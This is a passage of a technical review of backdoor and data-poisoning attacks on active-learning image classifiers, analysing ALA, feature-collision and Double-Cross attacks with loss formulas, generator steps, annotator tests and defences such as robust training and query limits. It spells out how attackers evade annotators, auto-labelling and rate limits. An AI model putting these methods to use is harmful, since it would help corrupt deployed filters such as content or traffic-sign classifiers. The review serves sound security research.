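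A first batch like this would also look odd to anyone who counted the labels. At least 45 of the 100 images would belong to a single class, compared with about ten if ten classes were equally represented. With 1 per cent of the pool poisoned, 73 would belong to the target class. The attacker could avoid this by planting fewer images, but the backdoor would be weaker.

### Why selection is not enough

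Zhi and colleagues found that a poisoned image can be selected for the training set without the model learning anything about the trigger. This happened with their second trigger, a small patch on images that they had first distorted to make them hard for the model to recognise. The table compares the two triggers with 1 per cent of the pool poisoned and 15 rounds of search. The last column shows the results when the researchers put all the poisoned images into the first batch themselves.

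| Trigger | Dataset | Selected under entropy | Success under entropy | Success under random choice | Success with all poison forced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 48% | 20% | 60% |
| Wave | Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 34% | 22% | 32% |
| Wave | SVHN | 86% | 94% | 84% | 94% |
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 34% | 12% | 67% |
| Patch | Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 22% | 13% | 48% |
| Patch | SVHN | 67% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

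On SVHN, the learner chose two-thirds of the images with the patch, yet attack success stayed at the level of a model with no backdoor. Forcing the learner to include the remaining third made no difference. This result appears under CIFAR-10 in the paper's main text but under SVHN in the figure caption. The appendix results support the caption, since the patch had some effect on CIFAR-10.

The appendix reports a higher selection rate, 100 per cent, for the patch on SVHN with half as much poison. But that table is identical to the one for the wave, including the row for random choice. One of them is probably a copy, so the 67 per cent figure is safer to rely on.

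Zhi and colleagues use the term "estimated upper bound" for the results when all the poison is forced into the training set. The attack sometimes exceeded this bound, as the table shows for Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5 per cent poison, the attack on least-confidence sampling reached 48.2 per cent, compared with a bound of 46.0 per cent. The bound is the same for any number of search rounds, so the researchers presumably measured it on a single set of poisoned images. The search produces different images, some of which may carry the trigger better. The two-point gap could also be chance, as each result comes from only three random seeds.

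With the patch on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 per cent poison, the learner chose 81 per cent of the poisoned images, but attack success was 25 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when all of them were forced in. Missing a fifth of the images seems too small a loss to explain the difference. The noise and blur that made the learner uncertain about the images may also have made them less effective at implanting the backdoor. If so, an attacker who searches only for uncertainty gets more images selected but weakens each one.

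Zhi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between the selection rate and attack success on CIFAR-10. They calculated it only for the wave trigger, using successive cycles of the same runs, which are not independent measurements. The patch trigger's results on SVHN show that a high selection rate may contribute little to attack success with another trigger.

### Margin sampling

The attack had much less effect on margin sampling. On CIFAR-10, the search raised the selection rate to 35.5 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same wave trigger and amount of poison, it raised the rate to only 11.8 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent under random choice.

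This doesn't show that margin sampling is hard to attack, because the search always maximised entropy, and an image with high entropy can still have a wide margin. Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.28 for one class and 0.08 for each of the other nine. The entropy is 2.17, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes, but the margin is 0.20, so margin sampling would rank any image whose top two classes were nearly tied above this one. An attacker who knew that the developer used margin sampling could search for narrow margins instead, and might do much better.

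Entropy sampling also gave the developer little or no gain in accuracy to offset the risk. After the CIFAR-10 attack with the wave trigger and 0.5 per cent poison, accuracy on the clean shifted images was slightly higher under random choice (57.8 per cent) than under margin (57.2), least confidence (56.6) or entropy (55.2). On Fashion-MNIST, entropy and least confidence beat random choice by only about two points.

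### What if the attacker has a different model?

ALA lost its advantage when the learner ranked the pool with a model other than the one the attacker had used. Zhi and colleagues tried models with a different architecture and models that started from different random parameters. In both cases, the selection of poisoned images and the attack's success fell to about the level of random choice, though the researchers give no figures. Standard methods for making attacks transfer between models, such as preparing the images against several models at once, did not help.

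They found that two models can perform equally well and still be uncertain about different images. Both may recognise a clear photograph of a dog, but the exact position of the boundary between dogs and cats depends on chance differences in training. An attacker without access to the model's parameters might train a substitute, but this is unlikely to work because ALA's images are tuned to the exact position of the boundary.

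The attacker needs the same model that will rank the pool. An insider might have it, and so might someone who extracts it from a phone or a car. Extraction is useful when the developer is adapting a deployed model, because the model in the product may be the one used for the first query. If training starts from scratch, the first ranking comes from a model that has never left the developer's computers.

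An outsider could try to reconstruct the boundary by sending the model many inputs. Miller and colleagues doubt that this is practical between cycles, because the attacker has limited time and needs more inputs as the number of features grows. Their objection is somewhat weaker for ALA, which relies on the first batch, because a deployed model may stay unchanged for months before the developer adapts it. Even so, it isn't clear that a reconstruction would be uncertain about the same images as the original. This problem also applies to Double-Cross, an attack by an outsider with less access.

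### Steering the learner through a public model

An attacker may not need access to the whole model if part of it is public. Developers with few labels often use a large pretrained network as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. They keep the extractor's parameters fixed and train only a small classifier on the vectors. Müller and Böttinger (2021) attacked this arrangement in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*. Their attacker can download the extractor and add examples to the pool, but cannot see the classifier, change labels or find out the query strategy.

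The attack makes images of different things look identical to the classifier. Let *f* be the feature extractor, *x* an ordinary image and *δ* a small change to its pixels. For each image, the attacker looks for the *δ* that minimises

‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *μ*‖ + *β*‖*δ*‖.

The first term pulls the image's feature vector towards a fixed point *μ*, the same for every poisoned image. The second keeps the change too small for people to notice, and *β* sets the balance between the two. Afterwards, a bird, a horse and a dog still look like themselves to a person but have almost the same feature vector. Müller and Böttinger call this a feature collision.

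The collision keeps the learner uncertain even after it gets labels. Annotators correctly label the images "bird", "horse" and "dog", so the classifier receives one feature vector with many different labels. It must make the same prediction for all of them, and at best that prediction matches the proportions of the labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1, which gives the highest possible entropy. Labelling more of these images never resolves the uncertainty, so the learner keeps selecting them.

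Müller and Böttinger set every number in *μ* to zero. They reason that ordinary images almost never produce such a vector, so the classifier is unsure about it from the start. There is also a mathematical reason if the classifier has one layer. It multiplies the features by its weights and adds a constant for each class, so if the features are all zero, only the constants remain, and these are likely to be similar early in training.

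In the experiments, the learner began with 20 clean labels, then used entropy to choose 500 examples for labelling from a pool that contained 500 poisoned ones. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a set of larger photographs) and recordings of spoken commands. With a one-layer classifier, the learner used all 500 queries on poisoned examples in every dataset. With two layers, it chose between 83 and 99.8 per cent of the poisoned examples.

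The paper's headline figure, 94.8 per cent control over the learner's queries when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 50 to 1, is the mean of the six results. The actual ratio varied from about 7 to 1 on STL-10 to about 76 to 1 on CIFAR-10, where random choice would have picked only 1.3 per cent of the poison. Each poisoned example took one to two minutes to prepare on an ordinary laptop processor, so all 500 would take between 10 and 16 hours.

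The attacker did not need to know the query strategy to prepare these examples, but Müller and Böttinger tested only entropy sampling. They also assumed that the attacker had the same extractor as the developer. This is more plausible than assuming that the attacker had the developer's own model, since many developers use the same few public networks.

Feature collision is a poisoning attack but not a backdoor, because it has no trigger or target class and it lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. On STL-10, accuracy fell from 86 to 35 per cent for the one-layer classifier, which any routine test would reveal, and from 84 to 70 per cent for the two-layer classifier.

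Turning the collision into a backdoor would be difficult. The collided images stay uncertain because their labels conflict, but a clean-label backdoor needs all the poisoned images to come from the target class. If they shared both a feature vector and a label, the classifier would soon learn to associate the two and become confident about the remaining images, so the learner would stop querying them. Large batches would help the attacker, because the learner picks a whole batch before it gets any of the labels. ALA's poisoned images also belonged to a single class, and nearly all the ones the learner selected were in the first batch.

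The tiny pixel changes are also fragile. In his doctoral dissertation, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, Müller (2022) repeated the STL-10 attack after shifting every image sideways by one to three pixels. The learner then chose 44 to 52 per cent of the poisoned images instead of all of them, and accuracy returned almost to normal. The learner still chose poisoned images at about four times the rate expected from random choice, so the shift did more to make them harmless than to keep them out. When the extractor was retrained very slightly, the learner still chose every poisoned image.

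### What about learners that look for variety?

Both attacks target uncertainty, which some query strategies don't measure. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes one such strategy, Core-Set, which repeatedly picks the example farthest from its nearest labelled or already chosen neighbour in the classifier's internal representation. Core-Set doesn't use the predicted probabilities, so tuning an image for high entropy, as ALA does, doesn't directly make it more likely to be chosen.

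Feature collision should work badly against Core-Set. The learner might pick one collided image because it lies far from everything else. The others would then rank at the bottom, because they would be very close to an image already chosen.

BADGE, another strategy covered in the same paper, combines uncertainty with variety. For each example, it computes the gradient of the training loss for the classifier's last layer. It tends to pick examples whose gradients are large, which indicates uncertainty, and different from one another. For a one-layer classifier, the gradient for the weights is the prediction error multiplied by the features. If the features are all zero, so is this gradient, and BADGE would be unlikely to pick the image. An attacker could choose a different collision point, but the poisoned images' features would still be too similar for BADGE to pick many of them.

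An attacker who knew that the developer used Core-Set would do better to spread the poisoned images out, so that each is far from the labelled data and from the other poisoned images. This may be easiest before the first query, when the model has not yet learned the trigger. He and colleagues found that randomly chosen poisoned images tend to cluster inside a backdoored model, so the attacker's images may move closer together once the model has learned the trigger. Core-Set would then pick few of the poisoned images still in the pool.

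Spreading the poisoned images out might also strengthen the backdoor. *Diversity Matters* (2026) proposes poisoning images that cover the range of features in the data. Across three datasets and two attacks, this gave the highest average attack success in every setting, without lowering clean accuracy. The method does not try to influence a learner's queries, but it suggests that the varied images Core-Set tends to select could also carry a trigger well.

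Zhi and colleagues left attacks on diversity-based and hybrid strategies to future work, and still no published backdoor attack seems to be designed for either. Researchers could start by running ALA unchanged against Core-Set and BADGE, then replace its search for high-entropy images with a search for images far from the labelled data and from one another.

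## Can an outsider who controls no labels plant a backdoor?

Anyone can upload an image to an advertising platform, but only the platform's annotators can label it. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) showed that an outsider can plant a backdoor under these conditions even if the annotators label the images correctly.

For example, a Double-Cross attack could target a classifier that screens adverts for racist content. The attacker uploads harmless adverts carrying a faint noise pattern that lowers the classifier's confidence. The learner therefore selects them for labelling, and annotators correctly mark them "acceptable". When the company retrains the classifier on them, it learns to link the pattern with "acceptable". The attacker can then put the same pattern on racist adverts, and the classifier will let them through. The attack is called Double-Cross because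 it manipulates both the learning algorithm and the annotators.

A Double-Cross attacker can only submit unlabelled images and query the model, and doesn't know its architecture or parameters. Zhi and colleagues, by contrast, give the ALA attacker full access to the model. In the grey-box version of Double-Cross, a query returns the model's confidence in every class, and the attacker also knows the active learner's query strategy. In the black-box version, a query returns only the predicted label, and the attacker doesn't know the strategy.

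### What the trigger has to do

The trigger must get the image selected, escape the annotators' notice and become linked to the target class during training. These requirements conflict. A small square in the corner of a cat photograph is easy to learn, but the model would probably still classify the photograph as a cat with high confidence, so the learner would not select it. Strong noise across the whole picture would lower the model's confidence, but annotators might notice the noise or fail to recognise the cat. Noise too faint for annotators to see might hardly affect the model's confidence.

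The noise that gets an image selected may also help the model learn the trigger. If noise makes a Rottweiler hard for the model to recognise, the noise becomes a more useful clue to the correct label than a trigger on an easy image would be. This is a plausible reason for the attack's success, but the experiments don't isolate it.

The attacker can also use a stronger trigger after training. Annotators see only the training images, so the trigger can be faint there and brighter in the images the attacker later submits to the finished model. In one set of tests, the researchers trained with the trigger at 2.5 times its basic strength, and brightening it to as much as 10 times at test time raised the attack success rate.

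### How the attacker builds the trigger

The attacker trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into noise patterns, by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of images of the target class and generate a trigger for each one.
2. Measure the strength of each trigger and penalise any that are too strong or too faint.
3. Add each of the remaining triggers to its image, pixel by pixel, and query the model with the result.
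4. Penalise triggers that leave the model too sure of its answer.
5. Adjust the generator to reduce the total penalty.

After training the generator, the attacker puts the same trigger on every image they submit, so that the model has a single pattern to learn.

The strength of a trigger *t* is its L2 norm, ‖*t*‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers allowed strengths between 10 and 30. Let *A* be the images in a batch whose triggers fall outside that range, and *B* the *n* images whose triggers fall within it. The total penalty, or loss, is

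*L* = Σ_*A* *m*(*t*) + (1/*n*) Σ_*B* *s*(*x* + *t*).

Here *m*(*t*) penalizes a trigger *t* whose strength is outside the allowed range, and *s*(*x* + *t*) penalizes a triggered image *x* + *t* that is too easy for the model. The lower limit on strength stops the generator from shrinking the trigger to nothing.

In the formula, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add up the strength penalties because a single conspicuous image could alert an annotator, but they average the selection penalties because an attacker can make up for a few unselected images by submitting more.

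The grey-box and black-box attacks differ only in *s*. A grey-box attacker can calculate the margin and sets *s* to 100 times its value. A margin of 0.9 gives a penalty of 90 and a margin of 0.1 gives a penalty of 10, so the penalty reflects the generator's progress even while the model still answers correctly.

A black-box attacker sets *s* to 10 if the model predicts the correct class and to 0 if it doesn't, assuming that the model is probably unsure about images it gets wrong. This is a crude guide, because the model may be confidently wrong, in which case the learner won't select the image, or correct but very unsure, in which case the attacker penalises a useful trigger. An advantage of the black-box attack is that it isn't built for a particular query strategy. The researchers acknowledge that a grey-box attacker who minimises the margin might do worse if the developer uses another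 formula.

### How well it worked

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues simulated a stream in which the learner requested a label for every image with a margin below 0.3. They report attack success above 90 per cent with no loss of clean accuracy. That figure must come from ImageNet, because average success on the two smaller datasets was well below it.

In the ImageNet attack with Rottweiler as the target class, 778 triggered images, about 0.06 per cent of the training data, passed selection and labelling. However, each had to show a Rottweiler, and an average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images, so the attacker supplied the equivalent of 60 per cent of a class. That many photographs of a common dog breed are easy to find, but images for a specialised medical or industrial classifier may not be.

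The researchers then limited the number of triggered images. Attack success fell with 256 images in a single cycle but was reasonably high with 512. Planting 256 in each of two successive cycles worked better than planting all 512 in one. The total was the same and the model processed each image only once, so neither the number of images nor repetition explains the difference. The weak link to the trigger that the model had learned in the first cycle may have helped in the second. But the comparison covers only one target class, so the difference could also be due to chance.

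Spreading the attack over several cycles also puts fewer suspicious images in each batch and lets the attacker use a fainter trigger. With Toy Terrier as the target class, a fainter trigger reached a high success rate after more cycles of retraining.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the researchers report results only for the black-box attack. They ran it for 50 cycles against each of the ten classes, with the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time as in training.

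| Dataset | Average attack success | Standard deviation between classes | Triggered images per cycle | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 12.1 points | 28 | 5,000 |
| SVHN | 48.1% | 8.0 points | 283 | 7,326 |

The backdoor was weaker on SVHN, although the model trained on ten times as many triggered images. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 85 per cent for aeroplanes and 68 per cent for deer. At 28 images a cycle, 50 cycles gives a total of about 1,400, but this probably counts the same photographs many times. The researchers' total for each CIFAR-10 class is exactly 50 times its 5,000 training images. A real outsider wouldn't normally have the developer's training images and would have to supply others.

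The noise alone is unlikely to explain the success rates. The black-box generator learned to make the model misclassify images of the target class, so its noise should push an unpoisoned model away from that class.

Model size had no consistent effect on the attack's success. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 82, 73, 64 and 78 per cent of the time against ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers respectively. Mendez had concluded that simpler models are more vulnerable, but she used the same fixed triggers against every model, whereas a Double-Cross attacker trains a new generator for each one.

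### A model that was already trained

All of these attacks began with a model trained on a complete dataset. The ImageNet classifier had learned from more than a million labelled photographs before the attacker submitted anything. The results therefore show that an outsider can exploit selection and annotation, but not that a small labelled set makes this easier.

A model trained on only a few hundred labels would be unsure about most images, so many triggered images would pass a fixed threshold without any tuning. Most clean images would pass too, leaving the developer with too many to label. The developer would have to make the threshold stricter or rank the images and label only the top of the list. Triggered images would then be labeled only if the model was less sure about them than about many clean ones. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect the attack to work with ranked pools too,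 but they tested it only on a stream.

The attacker also needs a model that the public can query. Companies seldom release a model trained only on a seed set, so Double-Cross mainly threatens products already in use, such as a content filter that a company keeps retraining on users' uploads.

### The test with human annotators

In June 2020, the researchers tested the annotation step on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform. SageMaker sent the images to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers used their own ResNet-50 model as the victim, so the attack affected no other customer.

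The test used two versions of a set of 500 ImageNet photographs from five classes. In one version, 105 of the images had grey-box triggers, and in the other the same 105 had black-box triggers. Three workers labelled each of the 1,000 images, choosing from the five classes and "unsure". The researchers followed the platform's standard guidelines, which don't mention malicious images, and gave the workers no warning. All 3,000 labels came back in less than an hour.

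Overall, 98.1 per cent of the triggered images received the label the attacker wanted, and 99.1 per cent of the clean images received the correct label. The table shows the three target classes.

| Target class | Attack | Clean images labelled correctly | Triggered images labelled correctly | Triggered images marked "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle | Grey-box | 100% | 100% | 0% |
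| Rottweiler | Grey-box | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Crayfish | Grey-box | 100% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Recreational vehicle | Black-box | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Rottweiler | Black-box | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Crayfish | Black-box | 100% | 91.4% | 8.6% |

Each class had 35 triggered images per version, so these percentages mean the attack failed on 4 of 210 images. All four showed crayfish, and workers marked them "unsure" instead of giving them a wrong label. The one-percentage-point difference between triggered and clean images could easily be chance.

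The choices were also easy. The other two classes were hummingbirds and great grey owls, so a worker who saw a blurred black dog had only one sensible answer. Telling Rottweilers from similar breeds would have been harder with noise on the picture. Nobody asked the workers to report odd patterns, so the test shows that they could still recognise the subject, but not whether they noticed anything unusual. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues concede that the trigger becomes visible when someone zooms in.

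The platform's selection step was a weaker test because all the triggered images were bound to pass. By default, the platform sent images with a margin below 0.5 to annotators, and the researchers used triggered images that had already scored below 0.3 with the same model. The researchers also did not retrain the model on the workers' labels, because they had already simulated what would happen if the images were selected and correctly labelled.

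No one can now repeat the test in its original form, because Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it from Ground Truth, the labelling service within SageMaker (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 (AWS, *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*). Existing customers can still use their own staff or an outside labelling company, but neither option does much to protect them from Double-Cross, which works with any annotators who label the subject of a picture correctly and overlook the noise.

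### Images that no person labels

When the model was confident about an image, SageMaker could automatically add it to the training data with the model's prediction as its label, instead of ignoring it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this with a trigger that makes the model confidently predict the target class, so that no annotator would see the images. They did not test this attack.

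Automatic labelling by a model could give an outsider false labels, which Double-Cross lacks. Suppose an attacker alters photographs of stop signs until the labelling model confidently classifies them as speed-limit signs, and also puts a white square on each. The system would add the photographs to the training set under the wrong label. The labelling model would learn little from them because it already predicts that label. But if the developer used the same dataset to train a different model, the alterations might not affect that model. The square would then be the best predictor of the false label, and training would produce an ordinary dirty-label backdoor.

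A related attack suggests that an outsider could plant a backdoor without controlling any labels. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) attacked models that learn from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. Malicious unlabelled examples making up 0.1 per cent of the dataset were enough to manipulate the trained model. Carlini argues that unlabelled data are easy to poison because people review them less than labelled data.

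Ground Truth's built-in version is harder to attack in this way. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, the service sends a random sample of the data to people and uses their labels to train and validate a labelling model. It then finds the confidence level above which the model's labels should be at least 95 per cent accurate. The model labels everything above that level, people label some of the low-confidence images, and the service updates the model and repeats. Because the service trains this model during the labelling job, an outsider would normally be unable to query it beforehand.

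The accuracy requirement alone offers little protection. It allows up to 5 per cent of the automatic labels to be wrong, so 100 falsely labelled images among 100,000 would barely affect the overall accuracy. The validation data also come from a random sample, which would probably contain very few of the attacker's images.

Customers who bring their own model instead of using the built-in algorithms may be more exposed. AWS's *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning* describes this option, and the 2020 test used such a setup. If the customer's public product runs the same model, an attacker can query it to learn which images the labelling system will accept automatically. A developer can guard against this by also sending a random share of the confident images to annotators, or by labelling with a model the public cannot query.

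### Training the model to resist noise

The Double-Cross trigger is a small change spread across many pixels, so a model that ignores small changes should be harder to attack. Adversarially robust training aims to produce such a model by penalising it when a slight alteration to an image changes its answer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier and continued to use robust training in every cycle.

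With robust training, the attack success rate was 15.5 per cent after 50 cycles when the trigger was at 0.75 times its basic strength. At basic strength, it was 23.2 per cent after 20 cycles, and the researchers thought further training might add 1 to 10 percentage points. The success rate against ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models averaged 67.7 per cent, so robust training reduced it by roughly two-thirds or more.

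The researchers still conclude that the defence fails, because even these rates would let an attacker do significant damage. That is reasonable for a content filter, where an attacker can submit many racist adverts and needs only a few to get through. But a rate of 15.5 per cent may not indicate much of a backdoor, since a model without one could score about 10 per cent and visible noise may cause further errors. The same test on an unpoisoned robust model would show how much the attack added.

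Robust training also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 95 per cent for an ordinary classifier to 90 per cent for the one in this test. Stronger protection would have reduced it to 81 per cent. The researchers did not try the defence on ImageNet because the available robust classifiers lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy there. They also considered filtering out anomalous images, but active learning is designed to select unusual data.

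### Would query limits stop the attack?

Training the ImageNet generator took up to 520,000 queries, or 400 passes over 1,300 images. At one query a second, that would take about six days. If each account were limited to 1,000 queries a day, one account would need about 17 months, but an attacker with 50 accounts could finish in 11 days. A company would therefore have to limit each customer's queries and also detect linked accounts or long series of similar images.

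Slowing the attacker down is more useful if the company retrains often. The generator learns which images the current model is uncertain about, and these may change when the model is retrained. If an attacker needs two months to build a trigger and the model is retrained every week, the model would keep changing while the attacker tuned the trigger to it. The same delay would matter much less if the company retrained only once a year.

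The attacker may also need far fewer queries. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stopped training the generator early, the victim model could still learn the trigger, but it was usually easier to see. A few generators produced inconspicuous triggers with few queries, though this depended heavily on their random starting point. In a black-box test, simple noise about as inconspicuous as the learned trigger succeeded around 60 per cent of the time. If an attacker can make such noise without querying the model, a query limit would not prevent the attack.

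An attacker could also train a substitute model using a limited number of queries. *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018) reports successful poisoning attacks based on such a substitute, but those attacks used wrong labels and aimed to make the retrained model less reliable, not to plant a backdoor. A substitute worked poorly for ALA, but it might do better in a stream with a lenient threshold, where an image only has to make the model moderately unsure. The attacker could submit more images to make up for those the learner rejects.

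Hiding the model's confidence scores would block the more precise grey-box method, but the CIFAR-10 and SVHN attacks succeeded without them. Limiting uploads may not help much either, because the CIFAR-10 attack added an average of only 28 triggered images per training cycle, and an attacker could split those among a few ordinary-looking accounts.

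## What changes when the model is retrained cycle after cycle?

Five poisoned images in a batch of 500 may be too few to plant a backdoor, but in active learning they stay in the labelled set, and five more can be added in every later cycle. Each cycle also adds clean images, which may weaken the backdoor, and retraining changes which images the learner queries next.

### How small doses add up

Suppose the developer starts with 1,200 clean labels and the attacker poisons five images in each 500-image batch. After *c* cycles, the poisoned share of the labelled set is 5*c* / (1,200 + 500*c*). The table also shows what happens if the attacker loses access after the third cycle.

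| Cycle | Labelled images | Poisoned, attack continues | Share | Poisoned, attack stops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 5 | 0.29% | 5 | 0.29% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 15 | 0.56% | 15 | 0.56% |
| 5 | 3,700 | 25 | 0.68% | 15 | 0.41% |
| 10 | 6,200 | 50 | 0.81% | 15 | 0.24% |
| 15 | 8,700 | 75 | 0.86% | 15 | 0.17% |

Over fifteen cycles of continuous attack, the number of poisoned images grows fifteenfold, but their share of the training set only triples and can never exceed 1 per cent, because only 1 per cent of each batch is poisoned. If a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as the language-model experiments suggest, repetition helps the attacker more than the growth in share implies. Spreading the poisoned images over several cycles may also help, since Double-Cross worked better with 256 triggered images in each of two cycles than with 512 in one.

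In most of Mendez's settings, attack success rose fastest in the first five to ten cycles and then levelled off. She concludes that models are most vulnerable early on, while they are still forming their internal representations. But success could also level off because it is already near 100 per cent, or because the poisoned share of the training set stops growing quickly. With 15 poisoned images in each 1,500-image batch, that share rises from 0.56 per cent after one cycle to 0.86 per cent after five, then only to 0.95 per cent after fifteen. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies the poisoned share, trigger size and model complexity as main influences on how readily a model learns a backdoor. Poisoning the same number of images in cycles 1 to 5 of one run and 11 to 15 of another would show whether early poisoning has a greater effect.

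ALA provides some evidence on dilution, because almost all its poison entered in the first cycle. The CIFAR-10 attack on entropy sampling still succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time after nine more batches that added almost no poison. The clean images in those batches did not remove the backdoor, but the poisoned images stayed in the labelled set and the developer retrained on them every cycle.

An attacker may be able to wait until a later cycle to poison the training data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) covers 11 methods for training a model on a sequence of tasks, and reports that poison added at any point could ruin performance on earlier or later tasks. An active learner usually keeps working on one task, so these results are only a loose guide to how long its backdoors would last.

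### Does a learned trigger stop further queries?

Once a model has learned a backdoor from poisoned images in the pool, the learner may stop querying the poisoned images that remain. Suppose the attacker puts 500 speed-limit signs with a white square into the pool, and the learner queries 100 of them. After the model has linked the square to "speed limit", both the sign and the square in the other 400 images indicate that label. The model should therefore classify them confidently, and uncertainty sampling should pass them over. This is an inference from how uncertainty sampling works, and no published experiment seems to test it directly.

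The ALA results offer indirect support. Zhi and colleagues report the selection rate after the first and tenth cycles, so the difference shows how many of the remaining poisoned images the learner chose in cycles two to ten. Over those cycles it queried 9 per cent of the original pool, out of the 99 per cent that remained, so random choice would pick about 9.1 per cent of the remaining poisoned images. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with the wave trigger and 0.5 per cent of the pool poisoned.

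| Rounds of search | Entropy: poison left after cycle 1 | Entropy: share of leftovers chosen later | Margin: poison left after cycle 1 | Margin: share of leftovers chosen later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 7.0% | 95.4% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 24.6% | 2.0% | 82.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 1.3% | 73.8% | 5.3% |
| 15 | 10.6% | 0% | 67.6% | 4.6% |

The more poisoned images the learner chose in the first cycle, the fewer of the rest it chose afterwards. After a search, it chose far less than 9 per cent of the remaining poisoned images, which is about the share it would have chosen if they had merely lost their tuning when the decision boundaries moved and returned to average positions in the ranking. This suggests that the retrained model was more confident about them than about typical images. The numbers are small, though, because 10.6 per cent of 50 images is only about five per target class.

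The model may have learned to recognise the leftovers by features other than the trigger, since they belonged to the same class as the selected images and had undergone similar blurring and added noise. With the patch trigger, which produced a weaker backdoor, entropy sampling also chose only about 1 per cent of the leftovers after 15 rounds of search.

To find out, a researcher could set aside some triggered images of the target class, along with copies without the trigger. After each cycle, the researcher would record the attack success rate and the position of both sets in the uncertainty ranking. If the triggered images fell in the ranking as attack success rose, while the copies stayed in place, the learned trigger would be the cause of the drop.

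Mendez attacked the small network with two triggers, poisoning either the pool before the first query or each batch after its query. Pre-query poisoning ended with lower attack success in all 12 combinations of dataset, trigger and poisoning percentage. For example, with 1 per cent poison and a trigger that slightly warps the image, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 51 per cent for pre-query poisoning and 89 per cent for post-query poisoning. The learner may have avoided the poisoned images from the beginning, or only after the model had learned the trigger. Counting the poisoned images selected in each cycle would separate the two explanations, but Mendez reports only attack success and clean accuracy for this experiment.

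Clean accuracy also fell in that experiment, although she describes the loss as small. On GTSRB, her table shows drops of 16 to 32 percentage points with pre-query poisoning and 9 to 14 points with post-query poisoning, either of which a developer would probably notice.

If the model does stop querying images with a trigger once it has learned that trigger, images planted at the start will help the attacker less in later cycles. An insider who adds triggers after images are queried avoids this problem, but one limited to clean labels may run short of queried images from the target class. Mendez found that these images became scarcer over the cycles in some runs, including ResNet-18 on MNIST.

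The same confidence could protect a fully learned backdoor. If the model confidently classifies a stop sign with a white square as a speed-limit sign, uncertainty sampling will not send the image to an annotator who could correct it. If the backdoor is only half-learned, the model may give "stop" and "speed limit" similar probabilities. The learner then queries the image, and the annotator's label trains the model to ignore the square. An attacker who tests a weak backdoor on a system that learns from users' uploads could therefore help to remove it.

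### Triggers that change from cycle to cycle

An attacker with access to every cycle can change the trigger from one cycle to the next. Mendez tried splitting a trigger into parts and using one part per cycle. She also tried starting with a faint trigger and strengthening it over the run. She used both methods with LIRA and WaNet, two published triggers meant to be harder to see than a white square.

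LIRA adds noise that the attacker optimises against a model. In Mendez's description, the attacker looks for the noise *δ* that minimises

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *λ*‖*δ*‖,

where *f* is the model, *x* an image, *y* the target class and *L* the model's loss for that class. The first term pushes the model towards the target class, and the second keeps the noise small, with *λ* setting the balance. A further limit, *ε*, caps the change to any one pixel. WaNet shifts pixels instead of adding noise, as if someone had printed the image on a rubber sheet and stretched it slightly. Its main settings are the strength of the warp, *s*, and the size of the grid that controls it, *k*.

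In the split version, each cycle's poisoned images carried one piece of the trigger, measuring 5×5 or 8×8 pixels. The test images carried all the pieces together. If 1 per cent of a 1,500-image batch is poisoned, each piece appears on only 15 training images.

For the growing version, Mendez set the trigger's strength in cycle *t* of *T* to

*θ*ₜ = *θ*ₘₐₓ · *t*/*T*,

where *θ* stands for *ε* in LIRA and *s* in WaNet. With 15 cycles and a maximum *ε* of 0.2, the limit is about 0.013 in the first cycle, 0.067 in the fifth and 0.2 in the last. The average strength over the run is 53 per cent of the maximum, so the same number of poisoned images delivers a smaller total dose than a full-strength trigger would.

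Mendez compared both versions with a trigger at full strength from the first cycle, using randomly chosen queried images with false labels. The full trigger was usually faster. She reports that on GTSRB with Inception-v3, the full trigger reached about 100 per cent success within three cycles, while split triggers reached about 70 to 90 per cent after fifteen.

Her tables do not support that contrast. In this setting, final success is 57 to 88 per cent for full triggers and 52 to 99 per cent for split ones. The figures for full and growing triggers are also identical in nearly every setting, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The shared figures match her description of the growing triggers better. The next table therefore uses the separate results for full triggers on the small network from her comparison of pre-query and post-query poisoning. All the figures are for 1 per cent poison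 after fifteen cycles, and the ranges cover both piece sizes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Full from the start | Split | Growing (probable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 75% | 80–81% | 89% |
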